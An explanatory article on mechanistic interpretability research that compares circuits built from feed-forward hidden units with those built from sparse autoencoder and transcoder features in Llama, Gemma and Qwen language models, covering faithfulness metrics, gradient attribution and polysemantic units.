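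Arora and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) ablated large groups of units, rather than one unit at a time, in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model. They gave the model sentence openings such as "The parents", which calls for "are" rather than "is". Some openings put a second noun between the subject and the upcoming verb. They measured the margin, the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one.

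To test a circuit, they fixed every unit outside it at its average activity and calculated

faithfulness = (margin with the circuit − margin with no units) / (margin of the full model − margin with no units)

"No units" means all the candidate units are fixed at their averages. If the margin is 4 in the full model, 3.8 with the circuit and 0 with no units, the faithfulness is 0.95. The reverse test fixed the circuit's units and left the others free. If the circuit contains everything that matters, this should reduce the margin as much as fixing all the units, which gives a score of 0 on a measure called completeness.

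About 200 hidden units of the feed-forward blocks were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. The model has about 459,000 such units. The researchers counted a unit separately at each position in the sentence, so there may be fewer than 200 distinct units. The circuits were about as small as those built from sparse autoencoder features, although earlier studies had found much larger circuits when they used neurons.

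The results differ partly because earlier comparisons treated the coordinates of a feed-forward block's output as its neurons. The output mixes the hidden units, so a single active hidden unit can change all 4,096 coordinates. Of the two, only the hidden layer has a privileged basis. Switching to hidden units made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

The other change is in how researchers find the important units. Ablating each unit separately would take hundreds of thousands of runs, so they estimate each unit's effect from gradients. A common method, integrated gradients, moves a unit's activity in steps from its value for one sentence to its value for a matching sentence with the opposite answer, and averages the gradient along the way. It needs a separate gradient calculation for each step (ten in this study), and it can be noisy in deep networks.

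Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP, which needs only one gradient calculation. It treats the network as linear around the current input by freezing the attention weights, the scaling factors in normalisation and part of each activation function at their current values. It also halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two signals. If a unit computes 2 × 3 = 6, multiplying each factor by its gradient credits 6 to each, for a total of 12. Halving the gradients credits 3 to each, which adds up to the output of 6. A unit's score is the resulting gradient times the change in its activity.

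RelP closed the remaining gap between units and autoencoder features. It also slightly improved circuits made from autoencoder features of the feed-forward outputs, but not those made from features of the residual stream. The researchers used the simplified network only to rank the units and measured faithfulness on the original model.

Even starting from only the 1,000 highest-ranked units, the best method needed about 100,000 connections between them to pass 80% faithfulness. The search covered only feed-forward units, so it does not show what the attention heads contribute.

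A second experiment comes closer to testing a single unit. Arora and colleagues gave the chat version of the model 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they found 257 influential units and selected 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activity altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, led the model to name capitals of other states.

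The researchers also multiplied the activity of one unit in the "say a capital" group by factors from 0 to 2. This was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for instance from "Austin" to "Texas", on most of the 50 questions. An automatic description of the unit, based on other text, mentions the word "is" in sentences about state capitals. The unit therefore has a plausible name and a matching effect on the output, but the researchers did not test how well it signals that feature across ordinary text.

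The subject–verb result has the same gap. Each of the 200 units could respond to several unrelated features, and the result would still hold if the test sentences contained only one of them. A small circuit can therefore be faithful on a particular task even if every unit in it is polysemantic. Any advantage of autoencoder features would have to appear across many kinds of text.

### Transcoder features that copy units

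Transcoders are sparse dictionaries that imitate feed-forward blocks. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open-source transcoders for models in the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families to see what they add to the units already in the block. They found that many of the learned features were near copies of single units.

Each unit in these models computes two weighted sums of the input, u and g, passes g through an activation function, and multiplies the result by u. For large positive g, the activity is approximately g × u. If the two weight vectors are orthogonal and equally long, an input of fixed length gives the largest positive product when it points along their sum, and the largest negative product, with g still positive, when it points along the weights for g minus the weights for u. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each unit as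 two features, one for positive and one for negative activity. Each has its own input direction, and the two write to the output in opposite directions.

A transcoder feature counted as a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder both matched the same unit with a cosine above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the transcoder. Chance cannot explain such matches, because in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, a random direction's best match among the 20,480 input directions would have a cosine below 0.1.

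In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 6% to 37% of the dictionary but 58% to 83% of all feature activations, because they fire far more often than other features. Their share of activations was about half in late layers of the other models, though lower in the weaker Qwen transcoders. It was near zero in the early layers of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model.

In one layer of that model, a typical neuron feature fired only about a third as often as the unit it copied. The unit's activity still predicted very well when the feature would fire, with a median ROC area of at least 0.977. The feature therefore behaves much like the unit with a higher threshold.

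### Which features come back after retraining

To see which features survive a change of random starting weights, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and counted a feature as recurring if the other run had a close match for both its encoder and its decoder. Weighting features by how often they fire prevents rarely used entries from dominating the comparison:

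| Features in the dictionary | Share of activations from neuron features | Recurring share of neuron-feature activations | Recurring share of all other activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 32,000 | 25% | 93% | 8% |
| About 128,000 | 16% | 94% | 8% |
| About 1 million | 13% | 82% | 4% |

Most neuron features recurred, unlike most other features. Making the dictionary larger added few recurring features. The largest dictionary had about 22,000 recurring features, close to the layer's 20,480 units (counting each sign separately), but slightly more than half of these features were not neuron features.

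Neuron features also account for a much smaller share of activations here than in the open-source transcoders, so the recurrence result comes from dictionaries in which copying was less common. The transcoders in the table use a k-winner rule. The researchers report that an activation function that gives each feature its own threshold produced many recurring features that did not match units, but they did not investigate what those features were.

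The neuron features also did better on two other measurements. A layer's Jacobian is the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. A transcoder's Jacobian matched the original block's at about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron features alone did as well as the whole transcoder, while the other features alone reached only about 0.05. With the k-winner rule, the other features stayed close to their random starting directions (median cosine 0.48), while the neuron features moved far away. But with the alternative activation function, most features that ever fired had moved.

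A feed-forward block's output is the sum of each unit's activity times that unit's output direction. A transcoder has to reproduce this sum with a few active features, so copying the units that are often strongly active is an obvious solution. The recurrence of these copies shows that training reliably finds this solution, but not that the units are the most meaningful way to divide up what the block computes.

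### Strong and weak activity

If the units are already good features, a block that keeps only its most active units should be a good replacement for the original. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept roughly the 50 most active units for each token and set the rest to zero. The block was a poor replacement until they trained a linear correction to its output. With the correction, the model's predictions were closer to the original model's than with transcoders, although the block's output was further from the original block's. Some transcoders still did better than the units, at practical circuit sizes, on a score that measures how much of an answer a traced circuit explains.

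An automated test of interpretability checked whether the texts that activate one unit or feature can be told apart from the texts that activate others. When the test used only the strongest activations, single units scored about as well as transcoder features. When it used examples from the full range of activity, the units' scores fell noticeably further. Many units, like the Texas unit, are thus easier to interpret from their strongest activations than from the full range. A transcoder feature that copies a unit keeps mainly the unit's strong activity, which is probably one reason the feature is easier to describe.

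The opposite mismatch appears with specific word pairs. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for detectors of 1,500 two-word phrases. The best single units had a high average ROC area of 0.988. But the text that most excited the chosen unit almost never contained the right phrase, while for transcoder features it did in 75.6% of cases.

A unit can have a high ROC area for a phrase and still fire mostly on other text, because the phrases are rare. If a unit fires for every occurrence of a phrase and for 1% of other positions in the text, its ROC area is above 0.99. But if the phrase occurs once in 100,000 words, the unit produces about 1,000 false alarms for each correct detection. A unit that responds to one of the phrase's two words, or to the general topic, could easily fire this way.

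Shabalin and Piotrowski compared single units with features from eight transcoders on broader concepts, using the 113 classification tasks on which Kantamneni and colleagues had tested autoencoders. The strongest units matched or beat the features from all eight transcoders. Like the earlier ones, these tasks do not test the discovery of unlabelled concepts.

### What the units can and cannot replace

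These results contradict the general claim that feed-forward units are too tangled for tracing circuits. They also weaken one argument for transcoders, because a feature with a clear meaning may be copying a unit that already had that meaning. For example, earlier work traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 units in one layer. In the transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined, only the features that copied those units had strong effects on the answers, and removing those features' contributions cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

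Polysemantic units remain a problem, especially at weaker levels of activity. When the researchers asked a Gemma model to translate the Russian word for "red", three units in one layer responded, and each also had other meanings. Transcoder features combined two to four units and isolated "red" more cleanly. The researchers call this preliminary evidence that a dictionary can separate meanings that share a unit, but they are unsure whether the model uses the cleaner features.

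The results also do not rule out superposition in the residual stream. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model has 10,240 units in each feed-forward block but only 2,560 dimensions in its residual stream. Even if every unit had one clear meaning, the 10,240 output directions could not all be orthogonal, so later layers would still receive overlapping features.
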